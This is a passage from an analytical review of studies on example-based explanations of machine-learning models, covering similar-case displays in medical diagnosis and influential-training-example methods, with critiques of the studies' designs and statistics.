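True labels may therefore be necessary for neighbours to help, but the insulin experiment suggests that they are not enough. No experiment in the table varied only the labels. Researchers could do so by showing two groups the same three loans, labelled with the real decisions for one group and the model's predictions for the other.

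Cau and Spano also told participants the model's confidence in each prediction, which strongly affected whether they followed it. Participants followed about 88% of the right predictions that came with high confidence but only 57% of those with low confidence. They followed the two wrong high-confidence predictions 73% and 85% of the time. A clear statement of confidence may have left little for the neighbours to add. In an earlier stock-trading experiment that Cau and Spano describe, when the model made a wrong prediction with high confidence, people over-relied on it more with examples than with feature scores or rules.

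### Would people still beat a better model?

The loan, income and profession experiments showed participants far more errors than the models normally make. For a decision with two options, the person and the model together beat the model alone only if the person corrects more wrong predictions than she spoils right ones. With $a$, $O$ and $U$ standing for accuracy, over-reliance and under-reliance as before, this means

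$$(1-a)(1-O) > aU, \qquad \text{or} \qquad U < \frac{1-a}{a}\,(1-O).$$

Suppose someone corrects half of the model's errors about incomes, so that $O$ is 50%. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, where the model was right in 62.5% of cases, she would beat the model if she rejected fewer than 30% of its correct predictions. At the model's real accuracy of 80.8%, she would have to reject fewer than 12%. If she rejected 20%, she would be more accurate than the model in the experiment but less accurate than it in normal use. The complementary performance that Chen and colleagues observed might therefore disappear at the model's real accuracy.

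In the loan experiment, people made less accurate decisions than the model even with the extra errors. Averaged over the five groups that received advice, they were right 52% of the time, whereas copying the model would have made them right 62.5% of the time. They corrected only 23% of the model's wrong predictions and rejected about 31% of its right ones. To match the model while correcting so few errors, they would have had to reject no more than 14% of the right predictions.

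## Do similar past cases help medical experts?

Medical experts like having access to similar past cases, but there is little evidence that the cases improve their decisions. The largest study, with 302 participants, found no gain in accuracy. The studies with better results were much smaller, and the one that reported a large gain in accuracy had no control group. All six studies described here used stored images, recordings or videos, and none measured whether examples improved the care of real patients.

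### What training changes

Someone who knows little about birds can compare two bird photographs only by how they look, but a pathologist, who diagnoses disease from tissue samples, knows which resemblances matter. She can ignore a match between two samples that look alike only because a laboratory overstained both.

She also has her own diagnosis before she sees any examples. The examples can improve her decision only if she would otherwise have been wrong, which is less likely than with a beginner. But she can use them to test her diagnosis. Cai, Reif and colleagues (2019), in *Human-Centered Tools for Coping with Imperfect Algorithms During Medical Decision-Making*, worked with three pathologists for several months and found that they wanted to see the most similar images from several different diagnoses, to make sure they hadn't missed a possible diagnosis. The bird display with neighbours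 from several probable species served the same purpose.

The third difference is time. The doctor in Nguyen and colleagues' interviews hardly had time to look at an explanation, so doctors may not use a display that takes a minute to study, even if it would help.

### Two opposite results on skin lesions

In *Human–Computer Collaboration for Skin Cancer Recognition* (2020), Tschandl, Rinner, Kittler and 13 co-authors compared similar images with other kinds of diagnostic support. Their 302 participants came from 41 countries and included 169 dermatologists, 77 dermatology residents and 38 general practitioners. Working online, they diagnosed batches of 28 skin lesions, four for each of seven diagnoses, such as melanoma and ordinary moles. They diagnosed each image first without support and then with one kind of support.

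One kind was a neural network's probability for each diagnosis, and another was the network's probability that the lesion was malignant. A third was a set of similar images, with the four closest training images for each of the seven diagnoses. The fourth was the share of earlier participants who had chosen each diagnosis.

Accuracy rose from 63.6% to 77.0% when people saw the network's probabilities for each diagnosis (95% interval for the gain 11.5 to 15.2 points). It did not improve when they saw similar images, although they spent an average of 16.5 seconds on the images, compared with 4.6 seconds on the probabilities. They enlarged fewer of the images as the test went on.

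The comparison put the similar images at a disadvantage. The display showed four images for every diagnosis, regardless of the network's output, so it didn't reveal which diagnosis the network rated most likely. Participants shown probabilities received a prediction, while those shown similar images had to work out the answer from 28 small pictures on a website designed for phones. The result therefore doesn't show whether similar images would help someone who also sees the prediction.

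The network's average accuracy across the seven diagnoses was 77.7%, so participants who saw its probabilities would have done about as well by copying it. In a follow-up with 155 people, Tschandl and colleagues altered some of the probabilities to favour a wrong diagnosis. The altered probabilities turned a median gain of 9.5 points into a median loss of 6.3, and misled experts along with everyone else. The follow-up did not include similar images, so it can't show whether they would have helped people notice the errors.

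Tschandl and colleagues analysed the effect of experience only for the probabilities. People with less experience gained more, but the relationship was weak (r = −0.18). The 15 participants with over ten years' experience gained 13.4 points on diagnoses they were unsure of and nothing on those they were confident about (−0.7 points, 95% interval −6.8 to 5.4). The researchers counted an answer as confident if it was faster than that person's average.

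A smaller study got a much better result from showing doctors similar images. Gassner, Barranco Garcia and colleagues (2023), in *Saliency-Enhanced Content-Based Image Retrieval for Diagnosis Support in Dermatology Consultation*, recruited one expert and eight residents at a Zurich clinic. Each first diagnosed 100 images of skin lesions without help. After a day's break, they diagnosed the same images, rotated by 180 degrees, with the six most similar labelled images shown beside each one. Accuracy rose from 62% to 84%.

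These six images could belong to any diagnosis. If five of them were melanomas, the display effectively gave the reader a prediction of melanoma. The closest image had the right diagnosis for 95% of ordinary moles, which made up two-thirds of the image collection, and for 81% of melanomas. If the readers' images had the same mix of diagnoses as the collection, a reader who copied the closest image's label would have been right about 90% of the time.

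Similar images may have helped in Zurich because their labels indicated the likely answer, and not helped online because the labels were evenly spread. But the studies also used different retrieval methods, screens and participants. In Zurich, everyone saw the images a second time with support, and no group repeated the test without it, so some of the gain may have come from seeing the images again.

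Gassner and colleagues also report that readers mistook 53% fewer non-melanoma lesions for melanoma. That would spare some patients unnecessary surgery, but readers can also make fewer of these mistakes by diagnosing melanoma less often. For about a fifth of melanomas, the most similar image did not show a melanoma, and a reader who trusted it could have missed the cancer.

### Letting doctors say what counts as similar

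Cai and colleagues' tool, SMILY, searches for past tissue samples that resemble a new one and shows their diagnoses, but doesn't make a prediction. A pathologist can refine the search by cropping the image to the part that matters or by picking results and asking for more like them. She can also move a slider to see more or less of a medical feature, such as fused glands, which help distinguish grade 3 from grade 4 prostate cancer.

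The slider works on the list of 128 numbers with which a neural network describes each image. Pathologists first mark some images that contain fused glands. A simple classifier then finds the boundary between the lists for those images and the lists for images without the feature, and the direction at right angles to the boundary becomes the "fused glands" direction, $V$. If $q$ describes the new sample, the slider changes the search to

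$$q' = q + sV,$$

where $s$ is the slider's setting. With $s = 0.5$, SMILY looks for the nearest neighbours of a point halfway along $V$ from the original sample. About 20 marked images were enough to find nearly the same direction as the full set of labels.

Twelve pathologists each assessed six prostate samples, three with SMILY and three with a conventional search that listed the most similar images in order. The researchers had chosen samples that earlier pathologists had disagreed about.

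| Outcome | Conventional search | SMILY | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness of the images, from 1 to 7 | 3.7 | 4.7 | 0.025 |
| Effort, from 1 to 7 | 3.3 | 2.8 | 0.034 |
| Perceived capability of the system, from 1 to 7 | 4.7 | 6.0 | 0.01 |
| Would continue using it, from 1 to 7 | 2.67 | 5.58 | 0.001 |
| Diagnostic accuracy | no significant difference | | 0.55 |

All twelve participants preferred SMILY. Cai and colleagues say that it increased trust "without a loss in diagnostic accuracy", but the study was too small to establish this. Participants made only 36 diagnoses with each interface. Even if these were independent, the study could reliably detect only a difference in accuracy of roughly 30 percentage points or more. The correct diagnoses may also have been uncertain, because pathologists had disagreed about these samples. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that finding a subtle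 difference would take a full clinical trial. Both interfaces showed similar past cases, so the study can't show whether seeing such cases is better than seeing none.

The pathologists also used the tools to find out why a search had gone wrong. When SMILY returned a surprising diagnosis, they wondered whether the algorithm had made a mistake or they had missed something. Some cropped out the part of the image they suspected of causing the result and searched again, a sensible check that a fixed list of neighbours doesn't allow.

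The freedom to refine a search can also mislead pathologists. Suppose a pathologist suspects grade 4 cancer and moves the slider towards fused glands, a sign of grade 4. The search will probably return more grade 4 samples. If she takes them as support for her diagnosis, she is counting her own suspicion as evidence. Some participants felt reassured when a refined search returned more images from the category they had in mind, and one worried about putting too much of their own interpretation into the search. Cai and colleagues found no sign that this made diagnoses worse, but they recognise confirmation bias as a risk.

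### When the neighbours disagree

In *Intuitively Assessing ML Model Reliability through Example-Based Explanations and Editing Model Inputs*, Suresh, Lewis and colleagues (2022) studied a network that classifies single heartbeats from an electrocardiogram as normal or as one of three kinds of irregular beat. Their display shows a heartbeat's 50 nearest neighbours from the training data, a chart of their labels, and their traces overlaid. In an editor, users can stretch, compress, amplify or dampen any part of the heartbeat and see how the neighbours change.

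Eleven physicians and three medical students thought aloud while using three versions of the system. The first showed the predicted class, its probability and highlights on the parts of the trace that LIME scored as important. The second showed the neighbours instead, and the third added the editor. Each version included 12 heartbeats, four of which the network had misclassified.

| | Highlights | Neighbours | Neighbours and editor |
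|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with right predictions | 64% | 70% | 67% |
| Agreed with wrong predictions | 73% | 48% | 50% |

With highlights, participants agreed with wrong predictions more often than with right ones. Seven of the 14 leaned towards the right answer but convinced themselves otherwise after seeing the network's. Showing neighbours instead of highlights reduced agreement with wrong predictions by 25 points without reducing agreement with right ones. The margin of error on that difference is about 19 points if the two averages are treated as independent, so the difference is probably real but could be much smaller. As with the income and profession tasks, the study had no prediction-only condition, so it can't show whether the neighbours helped or the highlights did harm.

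Participants who did not agree with the network's prediction did not necessarily give the right diagnosis. Participants often wanted more information about the patient before committing to one. That would be reasonable in a clinic, but it could mean checking many correct predictions. The network was right about 98.3% of test heartbeats, so it would make about 17 errors in a thousand. At the rates in the table, physicians shown neighbours would question about nine of those errors and about 295 correct predictions. They would probably question fewer correct predictions in practice, since three-quarters of the heartbeats in the study were irregular, compared with about a tenth in the dataset.

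When the neighbours had different labels, eight of the participants looked for a medical feature that separated the groups. In one case, most of the neighbours were normal, but a participant noticed that the normal ones had a P-wave, a small bump before the main spike, while the patient's trace had none. The neighbours with one type of irregular beat had no P-wave either, so the participant chose that type and was right. Disagreement among neighbours is weak evidence on its own, as the spam example showed, but this participant had the medical knowledge to interpret it.

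Others took the disagreement as a sign that the case was ambiguous. One said they would have been split between the same two diagnoses and would order further tests. This is a good outcome that an accuracy score would not measure.

Sometimes the disagreement only confused people. Two traces could look the same but have different labels because the labellers had also seen the heartbeats before and after, which the display left out. Some participants guessed that information was missing. Another cause was that one type of irregular beat made up only 2.7% of the training data, and the system had few good neighbours to show. No participant seems to have guessed this, but they understood it once the researchers explained it afterwards, so a note about how common each type was might have helped.

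The editor made almost no difference to the agreement rates, although ten participants used it to test their ideas. One participant thought the network had classified a beat as irregular because it was narrow. The participant stretched the beat, saw the neighbours become more normal, and grew more confident in the diagnosis. But the test showed only that the network responds to width. It would respond the same way to a narrow beat that was really normal.

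### Showing the examples before the work starts

One way to save time is to show people examples when they are introduced to a system, so that they learn its strengths and weaknesses in advance. Lee, Ng and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Interactive Example-based Explanations to Improve Health Professionals' Onboarding with AI*, using a neural network that assesses stroke survivors' exercises. Patients raise a hand to the mouth as if drinking, and the network estimates how far they reach and detects whether they lean to compensate.

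For a given patient, the display shows the nearest neighbours in the training data, how well the network assessed them and how much therapists agreed about them. Someone who sees that the network often fails on similar patients should be more careful with its next assessment.

Sixteen therapists used the system with feature scores alone and with feature scores plus these examples. In each condition, they assessed eight cases, first on their own and then with the network's output, which was wrong for four of the eight.

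| | Feature scores | Feature scores and examples |
|---|---|---|
| Right decisions, of all decisions | 88.9% | 89.6% |
| Over-reliance | 11% | 10% |
| Under-reliance | 11% | 11% |
| F1 score alone, then with the network | 81, then 78 | 86, then 84 |
| F1 score on the network's errors, alone, then with it | 79, then 68 | 86, then 79 |

(The F1 score is a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 100. The reliance rates are recalculated as shares of the wrong and right outputs.)

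Lee and colleagues report that examples raised the share of correct decisions by 2.7%, but their figures differ by only 0.7 percentage points, or about one of the 128 decisions in each condition. The examples therefore had no visible effect on how often participants relied on correct outputs and almost none on how often they relied on wrong ones.

The network's errors lowered therapists' F1 scores less with examples, by 7 points instead of 11. However, the therapists were already more accurate in that condition before they saw any output, which suggests that its cases were easier or that the examples had taught them something about the task. The paper tests each drop but not the difference between them. In both conditions, therapists did worse with the network than alone, as one might expect when half its outputs are wrong.

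The therapists did work faster with examples, taking 45 seconds per assessment instead of 60. This is useful in practice if the result holds up, but the interactive display confused some of them, and easier cases may again explain the difference.

### Ten clinicians, very different reactions

The medical students who rated ECG prototypes judged only whether the matches were convincing. *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025) measured how clinicians used a part-prototype network that estimates a foetus's age from an ultrasound image. The explanations consisted of images and heatmaps.

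Nine sonographers and one obstetric registrar estimated the age in 65 images at each of three stages.

| What the clinicians saw | Average error | Agreement with the network |
|---|---|---|
| The scan alone | 23.5 days | 35% |
| The scan and the network's estimate | 15.7 days | 70% |
| The scan, the estimate and the explanation | 14.3 days | 73% |

The network's estimate produced most of the improvement (p = 0.008). The further improvement of 1.4 days with the explanation was not statistically significant (p = 0.6), and it could be due to practice because the explanation always came last. The test also treated the stages as if different people had taken part in each, whereas a paired comparison would usually be more sensitive.

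The network alone had an average error of 9.4 days, so the clinicians would have done better by copying it. This result is less damning because sonographers normally work out a foetus's age from measurements and had no training in judging it by eye.

Nicolson and colleagues measured reliance by how far clinicians moved towards the network's estimate:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{first estimate}}{\text{network's estimate} - \text{first estimate}}.$$

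A clinician who first says 180 days, sees the network's estimate of 200 and settles on 190 has a weight of 10/20 = 0.5. The average weight was 0.65 without explanations and 0.71 with them, which is not a significant difference (p = 0.58). Nicolson and colleagues also counted how often clinicians relied on the network when it was closer to the truth than they were and ignored it when it was further away. This share rose from 65.8% to 69.2% with explanations, which could also be chance (p = 0.3).

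Individual results varied widely around these averages. When the explanations appeared, one clinician's agreement with the network rose from 49% to 98%, while another's fell from 97% to 69%. Two agreed with it every time in both stages. Some clinicians' estimates became less accurate with explanations, while others' improved. Some of these changes in accuracy may mean little, because an individual's average error over 65 images can shift by a few days by chance, but chance is unlikely to explain why one clinician's agreement doubled.

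Clinicians who said the explanations were helpful tended to improve more (r = −0.74 between perceived helpfulness and the change in error, p = 0.014). Nicolson and colleagues suggest that people could tell whether the explanations were helping them. Alternatively, those who liked the explanations may have followed the network more, which would reduce their errors because it was more accurate than they were. If so, they might have done worse with a less accurate network.

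The explanations did not significantly change trust, though the ratings moved slightly towards distrust. Some clinicians found the explanations confusing or noticed that the network's method of assessing scans differed from their own. By the end of the study, the clinicians were also less comfortable about using such a system in their own practice (3.5 out of 5, down from 4.3, p = 0.046). Age, experience and earlier opinions of AI did not predict who would benefit from the explanations.

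## What do people do with influential training examples?

There is little evidence that influential training examples help people find a model's faults or decide when to follow it. Much of the research on influence methods doesn't test them with people. Researchers compare the influence scores with the results of actually retraining the model, or plant wrong labels in the data and check whether the method ranks the mislabeled examples near the top. A method can pass both tests and still produce examples that people don't know how to use.

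### Checking labels with a simulated inspector

Koh and Liang planted wrong labels in the training data of a spam filter. They took 4,147 emails and flipped the labels of a random 10%, or about 415. They then trained a logistic regression on the altered data and ranked the emails by self-influence, which is the estimated rise in the loss on an email if training leaves out that same email. For logistic regression, their formulas give

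$$\text{self-influence} \approx \frac{1}{n}\,(1-p)^2\; x^{\top} H^{-1} x,$$

where $x$ lists the words in the email, $p$ is the probability that the filter gives to the email's recorded label, and $n$ and $H$ are the number of training emails and the Hessian, as before. The factor $(1-p)^2$ is large when the filter disagrees with the label. If the filter gives a flipped label a 10% chance, the factor is 0.81, compared with 0.01 for a label to which it gives 90%. The rest of the formula is large for emails with unusual wording, because few other emails hold the weights of those words in place.

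A program then simulated the inspection by working down the ranking and correcting every flipped label it reached. Koh and Liang repeated this 40 times with different flipped labels. Checking emails in order of self-influence repaired the data with fewer checks than starting with the highest training loss or checking at random. Because a program did the checking, the experiment didn't measure whether people recognise a wrong label, how long they take or how many correct labels they change by mistake.

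These omissions can reverse the advice. Suppose a real inspector checks the top 600 emails, of which 300 have flipped labels. She recognises 80% of the wrong labels and changes 5% of the right ones. She corrects 240 labels and spoils 15, which leaves 190 errors in the dataset, compared with 115 for the simulated inspector. If she then checks the other 3,547 emails, she corrects another 92 labels but spoils about 172, so she makes the data worse. The simulated inspector never spoils a label, so checking more emails can't make its data worse.

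A 5% rate of mistaken changes may also be too low for the top of the list, because the correctly labelled emails there tend to be unusual and hard to judge. Randomly flipped labels are probably easier to recognise as wrong than real labelling mistakes, since people tend to mislabel ambiguous emails and a second person may make the same mistake.

Teso and colleagues (2021), in *Interactive Label Cleaning with Example-based Explanations*, propose showing annotators why they are being asked to check a label. When the model flags a new example's label as suspicious, their method, CINCER, looks for a training example that strongly supports the suspicion and asks the annotator to relabel either example or both. Suppose an annotator marks a delivery notice as legitimate, but a spam filter predicts spam. CINCER might show her a receipt from the courier that somebody mislabelled as spam, and she could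 correct the receipt's label instead of the notice's. CINCER looks for an example that is both influential and visibly related to the new one, because the nearest neighbour might have had little influence on the filter, and the most influential email might have no visible connection with the notice.

Teso and colleagues report that their method of choosing these examples worked better than more complex methods, but this result doesn't show how real annotators would respond. An annotator who trusts the filter too much might change the notice's label to "spam", and the two emails' labels would then agree but both be wrong.

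### Looking for a fault nobody has pointed out

Influential examples can look very informative to someone who already knows what is wrong with the model. Koh and Liang trained a model to predict which diabetic patients would be readmitted to hospital within 30 days. The data included 24 children under ten, three of whom had been readmitted. Koh and Liang removed 20 of the children who had not been readmitted, and the resulting model misclassified many children in the test data. They then picked one misclassified child and computed how much each training case influenced the model's prediction for that child. The four children left in the training data were each 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patient.

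However, Koh and Liang knew that the fault concerned children, so they knew which error to examine and what to look for in the results. A developer without this knowledge would see four patients with 127 features each and have to notice that age was the important feature.

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether people can find a fault that nobody has described to them. A spurious signal is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no real connection to the task. In one case, the researchers added a hospital's tag to the hand X-rays of all children in the "pre-puberty" class and trained a network to estimate bone age. Their other signals were a striped pattern and a blurred background.

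To confirm that a network relied on a signal, the researchers added the signal to images that the network had placed in other classes. They counted the network as faulty if it then placed more than 85% of these images in the class associated with the signal. For a network to count as normal, that share had to be below 10% for every signal and class.

They first examined the rankings of training cases without participants. For X-rays without the tag, a statistical test could not distinguish the faulty network's rankings from the normal one's. For X-rays with the tag, the faulty network's top-ranked cases belonged to the correct class more often than the normal network's did. The fault thus improved a score that researchers sometimes treat as a sign of a good explanation. To discover the fault, a person would have to choose an X-ray with a tag and then notice that the top-ranked training images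 had tags too.

In the experiment with people, 200 participants rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend each of the dog-breed classifiers they were shown. The researchers warned one group about possible spurious signals but not the other. Participants saw the predictions alone or with one of three explanations: influential training images, a heatmap, or a score from TCAV, a method that measures how much a class depends on a concept the user chooses, such as "tag". The table gives the median ratings.

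| Explanation | No warning: normal model | No warning: faulty model | Warning: normal model | Warning: faulty model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influential examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Heatmap | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

When people weren't warned, influential examples significantly lowered their ratings of the faulty model, but did the same for the normal one. People became more cautious but no better at telling the models apart. Among people who were warned, only those who saw TCAV scores clearly rejected the faulty model. TCAV gives a score for the suspected signal, whereas someone looking at training images has to spot the signal themselves.

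Medians on a five-point scale are coarse, and the researchers compared explanations with one another for each model but did not directly test whether people who saw influential examples rated the faulty model lower than the normal one. These figures could therefore hide a small difference. The influence scores were also approximate, because the researchers computed them on a simpler model that imitated the network (the two models' outputs had a correlation of 0.87). Experienced developers might have done better, but only 51 of the 200 participants were machine-learning researchers or practitioners, and 52 had no familiarity with the subject.

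The experiment also had no random-example control, which would be especially useful for this kind of fault. If every X-ray in the pre-puberty class has a tag, ten randomly chosen X-rays from that class will show the tag as clearly as the ten most influential ones. A developer might find the fault by browsing the training data one class at a time, without computing influence scores.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues, more optimistically, that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown spurious signals. It proposes a way to score different kinds of explanation on how well they reveal these signals. But even if a score shows that an explanation contains a clue, a person might not notice it.

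Adebayo and colleagues used only images and don't know whether their findings apply to other kinds of data. The problem could be harder with language models that generate text. An influential example may be a long passage with no label to correct, and a developer needs more time to read ten passages than to look at ten photographs.

### Why unusual cases come first

For logistic regression, the estimated influence of a training email on the prediction for another email is

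$$\tau \approx \pm\,\frac{1}{n}\,(1-p_{\text{test}})\,(1-p)\; x_{\text{test}}^{\top} H^{-1} x,$$

with a plus sign if the two emails have the same label and a minus sign if they don't. The factor $(1-p)$ depends only on the training email, so an email that the filter fits badly gets a boost in the ranking for every prediction.

The last part of the formula measures how closely two emails are related in the filter's terms. Suppose it is 1 for a mislabelled receipt and 4 for a typical courier scam, and the filter gives a probability of 10% to the receipt's recorded label and 90% to the scam's. Their influences are then proportional to 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 and 0.1 × 4 = 0.4. The receipt ranks first, although the scam is much more closely related to the email in question.

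RelatIF, the method of Barshan and colleagues, changes this order. One version divides each influence by the square root of the training email's self-influence. For logistic regression, that square root contains the same factor $(1-p)$, so the factor cancels. If the receipt and the scam are otherwise equally unusual, the scam now scores four times as high.

A network that guesses the language of a surname shows the effect. For the Russian name "Vasyukov", the most influential training cases were Russian names that the network had misclassified as Japanese, such as "Tokovoi" and "Bakai", while RelatIF returned names like "Gasyukov" and "Haryukov". RelatIF's cases still matter to the prediction. In a test with handwritten digits, Barshan and colleagues removed the top case and retrained the model. The loss on the test digit rose by 0.0106 on average with ordinary influence and by about 0.0085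 with RelatIF, but removing RelatIF's cases changed the losses on the training data less than a tenth as much.

Barshan and colleagues expected users to find these examples more intuitive, but they left the user study that would test this to others.

Nematov, Sacharidis and colleagues (2024), in *AIDE*, object that RelatIF can hide outliers that explain a prediction. Their method keeps an outlier if it resembles the case in question. It starts with training cases that have a strong influence, then selects a small set using a weighted sum of influence, similarity to the case and variety, with similarity weighted four times as heavily as influence. It also sorts the cases into four groups. For a parcel scam that the filter correctly marks as spam, they might look like this:

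| Group | Effect on the prediction | Label | Possible example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support | Helpful | Spam | Another parcel scam |
| Support by contrast | Helpful | Legitimate | A courier's receipt that asks for no payment |
| Oppose | Harmful | Legitimate | A genuine request for a customs fee |
| Oppose by contrast | Harmful | Spam | A scam that looks nothing like a parcel notice |

To show what RelatIF can miss, Nematov and colleagues added 110 French text messages to a spam dataset, 88 labelled as spam and 22 as legitimate. They then explained predictions for other French messages. Ideally, the supporting examples would be French spam and the opposing ones legitimate French messages. This was true of 99% of AIDE's supporting examples and 90% of its opposing ones, compared with 59% and 25% for RelatIF. The legitimate French messages had a high loss, so RelatIF ranked them lower.

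Ordinary influence did almost as well as AIDE on the French messages (91% against 93%), but worse on a rule about short messages with question marks. The comparison left out plain nearest neighbours, which would probably have returned French messages for a French message. Much of AIDE's success may therefore come from similarity rather than influence.

### Do influential examples help users?

Nematov and colleagues also asked 33 unpaid volunteers, including professors and students, to rate AIDE's explanations of three predictions, one correct, one wrong and one ambiguous. Thirty-one agreed that the explanation helped them understand the correct prediction, 26 agreed for the wrong one and 24 for the ambiguous one. (These figures come from the detailed answers, which differ slightly from the paper's summary percentages.) All 33 said that the contrast between groups improved their understanding.

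The volunteers gave their opinions of three explanations, but the study did not test what they understood. Nematov and colleagues decided not to compare AIDE with another method because participants might guess which one the researchers preferred. But volunteers who rate a single new method can guess that too. It would be better to show AIDE to one group and the most influential cases to another, without telling either group about the alternative.

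AIDE is also a problem for end users because someone has to decide whether a prediction is correct before choosing which examples to show, and that is what the user is trying to find out. AIDE shows only the two supporting groups for a correct prediction, the "support" and "oppose" groups for an ambiguous one, and all four groups for a wrong one. A user who mistakes a wrong prediction for a correct one will see only examples that support it.

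A developer is more likely to know that a prediction is wrong. In one demonstration, a classifier labelled a photograph of a fish as a dog. Nematov and colleagues noticed that every supporting and opposing example included a person, and suspected that the classifier treated people as a sign of a dog. They checked other photographs of fish with people in them and found more of the same error. Influential examples ought to help developers in this way, but Nematov and colleagues had designed the method themselves, and the misclassified photograph they started from had a person in it.

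In *Effects of influence on user trust in predictive decision making*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2019) showed end users influential training cases alongside predictions, as facts they could check, to try to increase their trust. In a related paper, *Physiological Indicators for User Trust in Machine Learning with Influence Enhanced Fact-Checking*, Zhou, Hu and colleagues let users explore training cases with different amounts of influence and investigated whether skin conductance and pulse could indicate how much people trusted a prediction.

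But checking that a case is real doesn't show that the user should trust the prediction. A user who checks the mislabelled receipt will learn only that it is in the training data with the label "spam".

### Reading influence as likeness

Even people who study the examples carefully may misunderstand why they are seeing them. *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior* (Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a model that decides whether the animal in a photograph is a carnivore. When the model classifies a cat as a carnivore, an influence method returns a training photograph of a tiger. The method returned the tiger because training without it would have changed the model's loss on the cat. But a person could also see the tiger as a similar case and conclude that the model treats cats and tigers alike.

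Now suppose the model wrongly classifies a lion as a non-carnivore, and the method returns the same tiger. A person who reads it as a comparison will ask why the model classifies the tiger as a carnivore but not the lion. She may notice the tiger's stripes and conclude that the model uses stripes to recognise carnivores. She could be right, but the influence score doesn't identify any feature that connects the two photographs. If her guess is wrong, her predictions of how the model will classify a zebra or a leopard will be wrong too.

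Jacovi and colleagues argue that people fill such gaps with assumptions about what the model has learned. They support this with psychological research on how people explain behaviour, but they did not test their hypothetical tiger example on participants. The participant in Dodge and colleagues' bail study who thought the model relied on only 22 people made the opposite mistake.

Barshan and colleagues' results suggest that treating influential cases as similar ones could be quite misleading. In their network for small photographs, only about 1% of the most influential training images were also among the nearest neighbours. With RelatIF, the share was only 3% to 6%. But they measured distance between raw pixels, which is a poor guide to what people see as similar, so the real overlap could be larger.

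AIDE makes this misreading less harmful by favouring examples that really are similar to the case being explained. But the more weight a method gives to similarity, the less likely it is to show influential examples that look different, such as the dog images that helped Koh and Liang's classifier recognise a fish. A developer might need to see those images to understand what the classifier had learned.

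Researchers could test for the misreading by showing all participants the same photographs of a cat and a tiger. They would tell half that the tiger is a similar training image, and the other half that removing it from training would make the model less sure about the cat. Both groups would then predict how the model classifies a zebra, and how its prediction for the cat would change if the tiger were removed from training. If both groups gave the same answers, explaining influence would not have changed how people understood the example.
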